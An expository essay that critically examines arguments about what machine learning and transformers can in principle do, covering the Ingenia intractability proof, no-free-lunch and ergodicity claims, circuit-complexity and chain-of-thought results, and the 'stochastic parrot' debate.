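They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has error-free data on what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$ of at most a given size $K$ such that

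$$\Pr\left[A \text{ picks a human-like behaviour}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

The situations come from the same distribution as the data, called $\mathcal{D}$, and each takes up to $n$ bits to describe. There are $m$ possible behaviours, and a person might show $h$ of them in a given situation. If there are ten possible behaviours and two of them are human-like, a random choice is right 20% of the time, and $A$ only has to do slightly better. Its margin over chance, $\epsilon(n)$, may shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

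The "Ingenia theorem" is that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random samples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most size $k$ always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no program of that size predicts $y$ with a probability above

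$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For large $n$ this is barely distinguishable from tossing a coin. The problem is to say which of the two is true. That sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for it would also give quick methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

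Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string $x$ as a "situation" and each bit $y$ as the "behaviour" that goes with it.
2. Run the supposed learning method on the samples, with $k$ as the size limit, and test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

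If a perfect program exists, the learning method must find a program that beats chance reasonably often, so enough repetitions will find one. If no program beats chance, the learning method cannot find one. The answer is therefore almost always right, and all the steps are fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance presumably has no fast solution, a fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They expect it to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks, and they say the same of single abilities such as language and perception. They attribute the apparent success of current systems to poor testing, and write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This makes the conclusion hard to challenge with evidence, so whether to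 accept it depends almost entirely on whether the proof is sound.

### Whose behaviour is in the data?

The flaw is in the first step of the reduction. The strings and bits in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unrelated to people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, published in a journal in 2026, Guerzhoy points out that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task but an arbitrary distribution in the proof, where the paper's appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on the distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

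The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply equally to other tasks. Guerzhoy's clearest example is sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. If "image" replaces "situation" and "bright or dark" replaces "behaviour", every step works as before, and the conclusion is that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones. But this is easy to learn. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists already accepted this, and it is compatible with there being a fast method for each particular pattern.

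Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they argue that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than any real engineer's. It is easier in some ways, such as her having perfect data. But they also require her method to handle every distribution, which real engineers don't have to do, and this could make her task far harder than a real engineer's.

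The restriction to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently is a possible defence, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has implied it is significant. The restriction excludes some distributions but still allows, for example, data in which each "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

A more promising repair would be to find some human behaviour that is unlearnable. One candidate is encryption, since people can carry out algorithms. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no learner can predict the result from the messages alone. But no other person could either, so this failure would not make a machine less human-like. Guerzhoy also doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since they have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper. If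 the data also includes the written steps, the task may become much easier to learn.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. Proving either side right would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which does not exist.

### No free lunch

People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorem as proof that general-purpose learning is impossible, which is a simpler version of the mistake about the distribution. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, each labelled 0 or 1. A learner has seen the labels of six and must predict the other two. There are four ways to label those two, and all four fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last, so its average score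 is 50%, the same as guessing. For any number of inputs, no learner beats any other on examples it has not seen when scores are averaged over every possible labelling.

The theorem is correct, but it averages over all possible labellings, and almost all of them are noise that never arises in tasks such as sorting photographs or translating sentences. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to give each 20-bit string one of two labels, but fewer than $2^{1{,}001}$ programs of at most 1,000 bits, so programs that short can produce almost none of the labellings.

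To do better than guessing, a learner has to favour some of the patterns that fit its data over others. Machine-learning researchers call this an *inductive bias*. Convolutional neural networks, for example, apply the same small filter at every position in an image, which suits photographs because a cat in one corner looks much like a cat in another. GPT-2's apparent preference for languages with related words close together is also an inductive bias, though nobody deliberately gave it one. Gold's theorem leads to a similar conclusion, since a learner that favours no language in his class over another has no way to choose between them.

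No free lunch therefore rules out a learner that is good at everything, including noise, but not one that is good at the patterns that actually occur. Whether a learner's bias suits those patterns is an empirical question. The Ingenia theorem is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because Perfect-vs-Chance concerns data that a short program may have produced, and even some patterns of that kind are too hard to find. But a proof that human behaviour is one of them would have to account for the possibility that a learning method has a bias that suits human behaviour, even if a blind search would take far too long.

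### Is there a stable distribution to learn?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible because human behaviour has no fixed distribution. They say that people and their surroundings are complex systems, and that such systems are *non-ergodic*.

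A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets each factor about half the time, and $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$, so that player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of the stake left.

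A learning system minimises its errors on training examples. The usual mathematical guarantee that it will also do well on new examples assumes that both kinds come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if the process generating the examples is non-ergodic, the future distribution will differ from the past one, and a low error in training "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They conclude that no machine will ever match human intelligence, because nobody can adequately sample it.

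The gamble does not support the first part of this. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rules never change. Anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two factors and their odds, and would then know the chances of every outcome in later rounds. So a process can be non-ergodic and still have a stable structure to learn. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but their conclusion then depends on a separate claim that human behaviour has too little stable structure, which does not follow from the mathematics of ergodicity. They also accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax, so there is at least some stable structure to learn.

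The second part infers from the lack of a guarantee that success is impossible, but systems often do well without one. Wei's small multiplication network, for example, was trained only on short numbers, so the standard guarantee did not cover much longer ones. It still multiplied those correctly, because it had learned a rule that holds at every length. Whether a learner can find rules that still hold in new circumstances depends on the task and on the learner's inductive bias, and no general theorem shows that it can't.

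Landgrebe and Smith's own account of people makes the problem worse. They are materialists who define intelligence as the ability to respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they say the human brain has this ability. So at least one kind of physical system can learn from a limited past and still cope with a world that has no fixed distribution. They answer that nobody could model such a system mathematically, because that would require the equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. This may well rule out an exact simulation of a brain, but a machine does not need one to do what a person can do, just as a chess program does not need to simulate a grandmaster to play well.

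Landgrebe and Smith's criticisms of the opposing evidence are stronger. Supporters of general AI often point out that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly reply that a network may be unable to learn a function even if it can represent it. They also question the standard tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

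Some of those benchmark flaws made models look worse than they were, because some tests rejected correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith, who claim that general AI is impossible, also warn against treating a bad test as evidence of inability. They acknowledge that models continue to improve on tests designed to prevent memorisation, though more modestly, and that the benchmark flaws do not support their claim.

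They do predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already wrong, since language models answer questions every day that nobody has asked in those words before. If they mean situations that follow new rules, the prediction is reasonable to test, but a failure would show only that the tested model, with its particular training, had not learned to handle such situations.

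## Circuit complexity and what a transformer can compute

Gold's theorem and its successors cover learners of every design. Computer scientists have also proved limits specific to transformers, starting from the fact that a forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. If the number of sequential steps a task requires grows with its input, then a long enough input should require more steps than the layers provide. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, makes this idea precise.

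### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate computes one bit from the bits that feed into it, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes given enough hardware.

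A single circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a task takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. Three classes of task matter here, and in all of them circuit size grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$.

- **AC$^0$**: The depth is the same for every $n$. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- **TC$^0$**: The depth is again the same for every $n$, but the circuit can also use threshold gates, which give 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1.
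- **NC$^1$**: AND and OR gates take only two inputs each, but the depth can grow in proportion to $\log n$. Doubling the length of the input then adds a fixed number of levels.

NC$^1$ contains TC$^0$, which contains AC$^0$. In the early 1980s, researchers proved that AC$^0$ circuits cannot compute parity or majority (whether more than half of the bits are 1). Threshold circuits can compute both, so TC$^0$ is strictly larger than AC$^0$. Most complexity theorists believe that NC$^1$ is strictly larger than TC$^0$, but nobody has proved it.

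One task that shows the difference is tracking the order of five objects while someone repeatedly swaps pairs of them. Two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so a circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. Each round has a fixed depth, so the task is in NC$^1$. It is also *NC$^1$-complete*, meaning every task in NC$^1$ can be converted into it with little computation. Working out whether a nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true is NC$^1$-complete too. If TC$^0$ circuits could do either task, the two classes would be equal.

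### Why a forward pass falls in TC$^0$

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that threshold circuits of fixed depth can do everything a transformer does in one forward pass. They assume that the network's state at each token takes up at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. With 1,024 tokens and $c = 2$, this is 20 bits. That is enough to record a position in the text but not to store the whole text. The proof builds a circuit for one layer at a time:

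1. A function of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible inputs. A circuit of depth 3 can therefore compute it from a lookup table, with one AND gate to recognise each possible input. For 20 bits the table has about a million rows.
2. An attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, first gives every pair of tokens a score $s(h_i, h_j)$, where $h_i$ is the state at token $i$. Each score depends on only two states, so a lookup table can supply it. The circuit does this for all pairs at once.
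3. The head then takes a weighted average of the states at all $n$ tokens:
$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s(h_i,h_j)}{Z_i}\,h_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(h_i,h_j)$$
A lookup table for $n$ states at once would be far too large. But threshold gates can add $n$ short numbers in some fixed depth $d_{+}$, and this is the step that needs TC$^0$ instead of AC$^0$. A second lookup table handles the division and multiplication.
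4. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, which takes one more lookup table.

Each layer uses three lookup tables and two sums, so its depth is $9 + 2d_{+}$. Reading in the tokens adds 3 levels, so a transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth $3 + (9 + 2d_{+})L$. The length of the input does not appear in this formula.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one simple program can print the circuit for every input length, which makes the family *uniform*. In a non-uniform family, each circuit can have its own answers built in, even answers that no computer could compute.

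The bound depends on the precision of the numbers a transformer computes with. If the number of bits does not grow with input length, transformers fall into the smaller class AC$^0$, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Allowing more bits does not help much, since Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$*, proved that the TC$^0$ bound still holds at precision far beyond what is practical.

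### Hahn's result on parity

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that no transformer with *hard* attention can compute parity for strings of every length. In hard attention, each head selects a single token instead of averaging over many. Later work placed hard-attention transformers in AC$^0$, which gives another proof, since parity is outside that class.

Real transformers use *soft* attention, the weighted average in step 3, and Hahn's result for them is weaker. If the scores stay within a fixed range, each token's share of the average is at most some constant divided by $n$. Flipping one bit of a long string then hardly changes the output, although the flip always reverses the right answer. The network could still be right every time, but its margin would shrink towards zero as the string gets longer. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem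 by multiplying the scores by $\log n$, so that a head can still concentrate on a few tokens in a long text.

Parity is in TC$^0$, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not rule out a transformer computing it. People who cite a transformer's failure on parity as an example of the TC$^0$ limit are confusing two different results.

### What the bound rules out

If TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ are different, no transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps, or evaluate every nested formula, in a single forward pass, but this conclusion fails if the two classes are equal. Other limits depend on weaker assumptions. For instance, if TC$^0$ differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in a single forward pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even this weaker assumption is unproved.

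At least one limit on transformers doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the strictest uniform version of TC$^0$ does not contain the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers like a determinant, but with every term added instead of some being subtracted. Chiang's bound places transformers in that version, so no transformer can compute every permanent in one forward pass.

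All these results are about a single network that gives exact answers for inputs of every length, so they don't give a length at which a particular model must fail. The pairing method needs only 20 rounds for a million swaps, and a 100-layer network could fit them in if each round took at most five layers. Merrill and Sabharwal say their results do not rule out practical transformers solving difficult problems when the input is relatively short. They also point out that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, as language models do when they generate text.

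### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input

In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal analysed transformers whose number of layers grows in proportion to $\log n$. These transformers can track the five objects by the pairing method. They can also solve graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path joins two given points in a network. They do this by repeatedly squaring the table of neighbours, as a deep threshold network can do to tell whether a figure is connected. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

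A transformer can do each round in a fixed number of layers if its input includes a blank token for every triple of points $(i, k, j)$. The token for a triple checks whether the table joins $i$ to $k$ and $k$ to $j$, and a token for the pair $(i, j)$ then checks whether any of its triples passed. This takes many tokens but few layers. Complexity theorists believe that no fixed-depth transformer can solve connectivity for graphs of every size. If they are right, letting depth grow even slowly with the size of the graph expands what a transformer can compute.

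A trained model usually has a fixed number of layers. To get more, its developers must train a deeper model or design one that runs the same layers repeatedly. The limit therefore applies to each model separately and doesn't set a level of difficulty that no transformer can reach. The limit Minsky and Papert found for loop-free networks with a fixed number of layers is similar in this respect.

### Chain of thought

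A model that writes intermediate steps gets another forward pass for each token, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. For parity, it can write after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give the example of the string 0010100:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
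|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Written after this bit | even | even | odd | odd | even | even | even |

The last entry is the answer. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so each pass only has to compute an exclusive-or. A string of 1,000 bits takes 1,000 passes, but the only part of a pass that gets harder is finding the right bit. The same method works for the five objects if the model writes their current order after each swap.

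In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues used this idea to explain why chain of thought helps. They showed that, under standard conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly evaluate every arithmetic expression, but that one of constant size can if it writes out the derivation. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that $T$ written steps are enough to do the work of any circuit with $T$ gates, since the model can write the value of one gate at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out in the same year how the power of a transformer grows with the number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise the main results for inputs of length $n$, most of which assume precision that grows with $\log n$:

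- With about $\log n$ steps, the transformer stays within TC$^0$.
- With about $n$ steps, it can compute everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time.
- If the number of steps can be any fixed power of $n$, it can solve exactly the problems in P.
- With no limit on the steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It is then *Turing-complete*.

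To simulate a Turing machine, the model writes a record of each step instead of storing the machine's tape. It adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

A language model's fixed number of layers therefore does not rule out reasoning in many steps if the model can write enough before it answers. It is still some reason to doubt that the model can reason this way when it has to answer at once. But the theorems about chain of thought show only that suitable parameters exist and that a network with those parameters makes no mistakes. Training may not find such parameters, and a trained network may make mistakes.

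### What training finds

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small four-layer transformers on parity without chain of thought. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of the training examples right. The TC$^0$ bound does not explain this failure, because there are only 256 strings of eight bits. The failure came from training, as it did with Bai and colleagues' multiplication networks.

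Altabaa and colleagues think the best explanation is *sensitivity*, an account that Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed in 2024. A task's average sensitivity is the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity this is all $n$ bits, while for majority it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, because most flips do not change which side is ahead. Hahn and Rofin showed that when a task is very sensitive to its input, a transformer that performs it is very sensitive to small changes in its parameters. The parameter settings that work are then isolated points, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. The same small transformers did learn majority, and some still computed it correctly on inputs eight times longer than any in training.

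### Can a model learn to reason at greater length?

Writing out steps also makes the text longer, so the working for a new problem may be longer than any in the model's training data. Kraus and colleagues studied which tasks a transformer can learn from short examples and still perform correctly on longer ones. They used an idealised learner from earlier work, which is given every example up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position, this learner succeeds only on tasks in TC$^0$, however long the chain of thought is.

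Most of the proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language for predicting what transformers can learn to do at every length. A C-RASP program moves information between tokens almost entirely by counting, for example how many earlier tokens were 1s. The whole chain of thought therefore depends on the input only through a fixed number of counts. If there are $m$ counts and none exceeds $n$, they can take at most $(n+1)^m$ combinations of values. A threshold circuit can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table with one row for each combination.

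Jiang and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that C-RASP programs with chain of thought can carry out any computation on strings made of a single repeated letter. Their programs simulate a counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is a few whole numbers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. Each written token records one operation, so the program can recover the value of every counter by counting tokens. For example, such a program can test whether a string's length is prime.

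Both theorems hold because the lookup table in Kraus and colleagues' proof is non-uniform. A string of one repeated letter contains no information except its length, so a table with one entry per length is enough, even if each entry took enormous work to compute. The theorem therefore limits how much information about the input the chain of thought can capture, not how much it can compute. This limit also excludes some tasks that are easy by the standards of circuit complexity, such as recognising palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions), which is well within TC$^0$. To recognise a palindrome, a program has to retain the whole first half of the string. A 40-bit string has about a million possible first halves, and the number doubles with every two extra bits, so a fixed number of counts soon cannot tell them apart.

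Kraus and colleagues also showed how to overcome the limit. They give each input token a unique label, called a signpost, which the model can use to refer to that token's position. In the chain of thought, the model writes down changes to values instead of the values themselves. Suppose a cell on a Turing machine's tape starts as $a$, and the chain of thought lists two changes from $a$ to $b$ and one from $b$ to $a$. Then $b$ has gained two and lost one, so the cell now holds $b$. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry. With signposts and recorded changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the length of the chain of thought grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. The vocabulary has to grow with the input, but a real model's input is limited in length, so a large fixed set of signposts would be enough in practice.

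Jiang and colleagues overcome the limit with a fixed vocabulary by adding an encoding of the distance between tokens. Their construction is much less practical, because the program writes filler until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes the input. For an input of 40 tokens, this takes more than two trillion tokens.

Small changes in the assumptions can also make transformers much weaker. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied the original transformer design, which has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. With fixed precision and no information about position, it can recognise only properties that depend on counts up to some maximum, such as "exactly five *a*s". It cannot tell whether there are more *a*s than *b*s, however many tokens it writes. If it never stops writing, it eventually repeats the same cycle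 of tokens forever.

The table sets these results side by side.

| Result | Intermediate steps | Vocabulary and position | Concerns | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | None | Fixed vocabulary, positions encoded | What is representable | Within TC$^0$ |
| Kraus and colleagues, limit | Any number | Fixed vocabulary, standard position encoding or none | What an idealised learner can extend to longer inputs | Within non-uniform TC$^0$ |
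| Kraus and colleagues, signposts | Any number | Vocabulary grows with the input | What an idealised learner can extend to longer inputs | Turing-complete |
| Jiang and colleagues | Any number | Fixed vocabulary, special position encoding | What an idealised learner can extend to longer inputs | Turing-complete |
| Ahvonen and colleagues | Any number | Fixed vocabulary and precision, no position encoding | What is representable | Only counts up to a fixed maximum |

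### From the theorem to "cannot learn"

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) uses Kraus and colleagues' limit to argue that "a pure Transformer cannot learn structural generalization", an important part of language. Wei defines structural generalisation as the ability to work out the meaning of every expression that a set of rules can produce, however deeply nested. English expressions such as "both true and false" can be nested to encode any logical formula, so the task is at least as hard as evaluating formulas. If TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ, the task is therefore outside TC$^0$.

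The argument is valid for the idealised learner with a fixed vocabulary, but it shows less than the conclusion suggests. Kraus and colleagues prove only that, for a task outside TC$^0$, there is *some* way of choosing ever longer test inputs on which the learner keeps failing. Those inputs could be far longer than the training examples, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that always succeeds on inputs twice as long as those it was trained on.

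People do not meet Wei's standard in practice. Wei reports that they struggle with three levels of one common kind of nesting, but defends the stricter standard by arguing that the grammatical rule itself has no depth limit. A linguist can reasonably study that rule. But Wei also uses the theorem to explain why transformers scored 40.6% on the structural parts of a language test, while systems with built-in grammatical knowledge scored 70.8%. A theorem about unlimited depth cannot explain the transformers' low score, because the test goes no deeper than 12 levels.

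### Comparing the theory with trained models

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. For parity, the running record in the table above did not work on strings longer than those in training. A record that adds an entry only when the parity changes, which for 0010100 is "even, odd, even", worked reliably at twice the training length. A C-RASP program can produce this shorter record by counting, so the theory correctly predicted which format would work. For the five objects, the models succeeded up to about 1.7 times the training length with signposts alone, and did better when they also recorded changes.

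Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, including multiplication and testing for primes, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. For numbers written as repeated letters, accuracy was at least 99.7% on inputs of up to 300 tokens. For binary numbers, accuracy was 100% with a special position encoding. Without it, accuracy was between 64% and 95% at the training lengths and below 1% beyond them.

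In a broader comparison, Altabaa and colleagues took seven theories of what transformers can do, worked out which of 19 tasks each theory classes as easy or hard, and checked these predictions against three sets of results. Two came from small transformers, tested at the lengths they had trained on and at longer ones. The third came from commercial and open language models with reasoning turned off. The last row of the table is a baseline that shows the score for predicting that every task is hard.

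| Prediction | Small models, training lengths (19 tasks) | Small models, longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC$^0$ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

TC$^0$ does worse than the blanket prediction in every column. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Altabaa and colleagues count every task in TC$^0$ as predicted "easy", when the theorem only shows what transformers cannot do and leaves those tasks open. Only two tasks counted as hard under the theory, both versions of graph connectivity, and all the models failed at them. But the small models already failed on graphs of eight points, where the theorem does not apply because it is about graphs of every size.

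C-RASP predicts the small models much better, though with some mistakes. Its programs can count tokens but cannot search for one by its content, so it wrongly classes as hard a task in which the model finds the last occurrence of a token and copies what came after it. For language models, C-RASP is less accurate than the blanket prediction. Those models also failed at majority on long inputs, a task the small transformers had learned. The language models' abilities evidently depend heavily on their training data and methods, which none of the seven theories describes.

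When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved most of the tasks at up to 128 items, the longest they tried, as one would expect from the theorems about chain of thought. A single forward pass is therefore a poor guide to what such a model can do in ordinary use. The remaining failures included binary addition, which is in AC$^0$ and so should be easy even without reasoning.

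Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the link between the formal results and trained models as a central challenge for the field. Part of this challenge may have no general solution, because the guarantees for the idealised learner hold once the training examples are long enough, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate that length for every task. Computable bounds exist for some restricted kinds of transformer. For transformers in general, a developer can know that training on longer examples would eventually work but be unable to calculate how long they need to be.

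## The claim that a next-word predictor cannot understand or plan

The most familiar argument about language models is that a system trained to predict the next word cannot understand language or plan what it writes. No theorem supports this argument, which rests on a view of what meaning is and on the observation that the training data consist only of text.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

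Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, gave the argument its most careful form in a 2020 paper called *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define *form* as whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. *Meaning* is the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to convey, which is usually about something outside language. The argument then runs as follows:

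1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside it.
3. Nobody can learn a connection by seeing only one end of it.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict how each person replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus can get away with vague praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

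The story supports two conclusions, that the octopus does not know what "coconut" refers to and that it will eventually give a useless answer. The second is a prediction about performance, and Bender and Koller made the same kind of prediction about real systems. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", found that it could not, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. But in the same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a larger model trained only on next-token prediction, got 100% of two-digit additions right when the prompt included solved examples.

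The octopus had read only the messages between two islanders, while a language model is trained on survival manuals and many accounts of bear attacks. With that much text, the octopus might well give good advice about the sticks, but this would not settle whether it knew what a bear is.

Bender and Koller also make a concession that weakens their first premise. They deny that a model trained on programs written in Java could learn what the programs do, but they allow that if the code includes tests, which specify what output a program should give, the data already contain some information about meaning. Ordinary text contains much that resembles such tests, including sums with their answers and reports of what happened after somebody did something. The premise is more convincing for the smell of coffee than for arithmetic, where most of what there is to know can be written down and it is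 hard to say what the text leaves out.

### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper concerns the harms of large language models, such as the biases they absorb from web text and the lack of anyone accountable for what they produce. The argument about understanding takes up about a page. The paper argues that when people communicate, they intend to convey something and keep track of what the other person knows and believes. A language model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so its text has no basis in an intention, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. The text seems coherent because readers interpret language automatically, whoever or whatever produced it. According to the paper, the model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences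 of linguistic forms" based on how they combine, without reference to meaning.

This passage combines very different kinds of claims. The claim that a model lacks communicative intent depends partly on what "communicative intent" means. The claim that it lacks any model of the world is about its internal workings, which researchers can investigate. The premise about training does not establish this claim, because a system might build a model of the world to predict text about it.

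Bender, Gebru and colleagues also had evidence from tests that researchers had altered to remove accidental clues, which showed that models relied on those clues. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which the model chooses the unstated assumption behind an argument. The language model BERT scored up to 77%, close to the score of untrained people. Much of its score came from cues such as the word "not", and when the researchers balanced the cues so that they no longer favored either answer, performance fell to the level of guessing. This was a good reason to doubt that BERT understood arguments. The result concerns one particular model, though, and would not be a reason to doubt a later model that passed the altered test.

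### Which claims a test can settle

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". Evidence about a model could refute some of these claims but not others.

| Version | Claim about the model | Could evidence refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | It only reproduces how often words followed one another in the training text | Yes |
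| Optimisation artefact | Its skill is superficial and will collapse on unfamiliar cases | Yes |
| Unreasoning | It has the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Only if the critic names the right kind |
| Frozen | It cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed after training | Yes, unless only a change of parameters counts as revision |
| Teleological | It has no goals | Only if the critic says what would count as a goal |
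| Social | It cannot be answerable for what it asserts | No, since this depends on what society accepts |
| Spiritual | It lacks something that no computation could supply | No |

The essay's main complaint is that critics can move from a refuted version of the claim to another version without noticing. Someone who calls a chatbot a "parrot" because nobody is answerable for its statements has a serious point, but that point gives no reason to expect the chatbot to fail at algebra.

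The essay dismisses the Markovian version by saying that language models are not Markov chains, systems in which the next step depends only on the current state. But a model with a fixed limit on how much text it can read is technically a Markov chain if the "state" is all the text it can currently read, though this description is not very informative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible states, and almost none of them occurred in the training text. A table of observed frequencies would be blank nearly everywhere, so the model must get its probabilities in some other way.

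Bender has sometimes made the claim about performance too. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to asking a Magic 8 ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. Taken literally, this is false. A random eight-digit number has about one chance in 90 million of being the right answer to a multiplication problem, but Bai and colleagues' small network, under the better training procedures, got nearly all of its products right. A more charitable reading is that nothing in the model aims at truth, so true and false answers come from the same process. That could be so at any level of accuracy, so it can't be used to predict how accurate a model will be.

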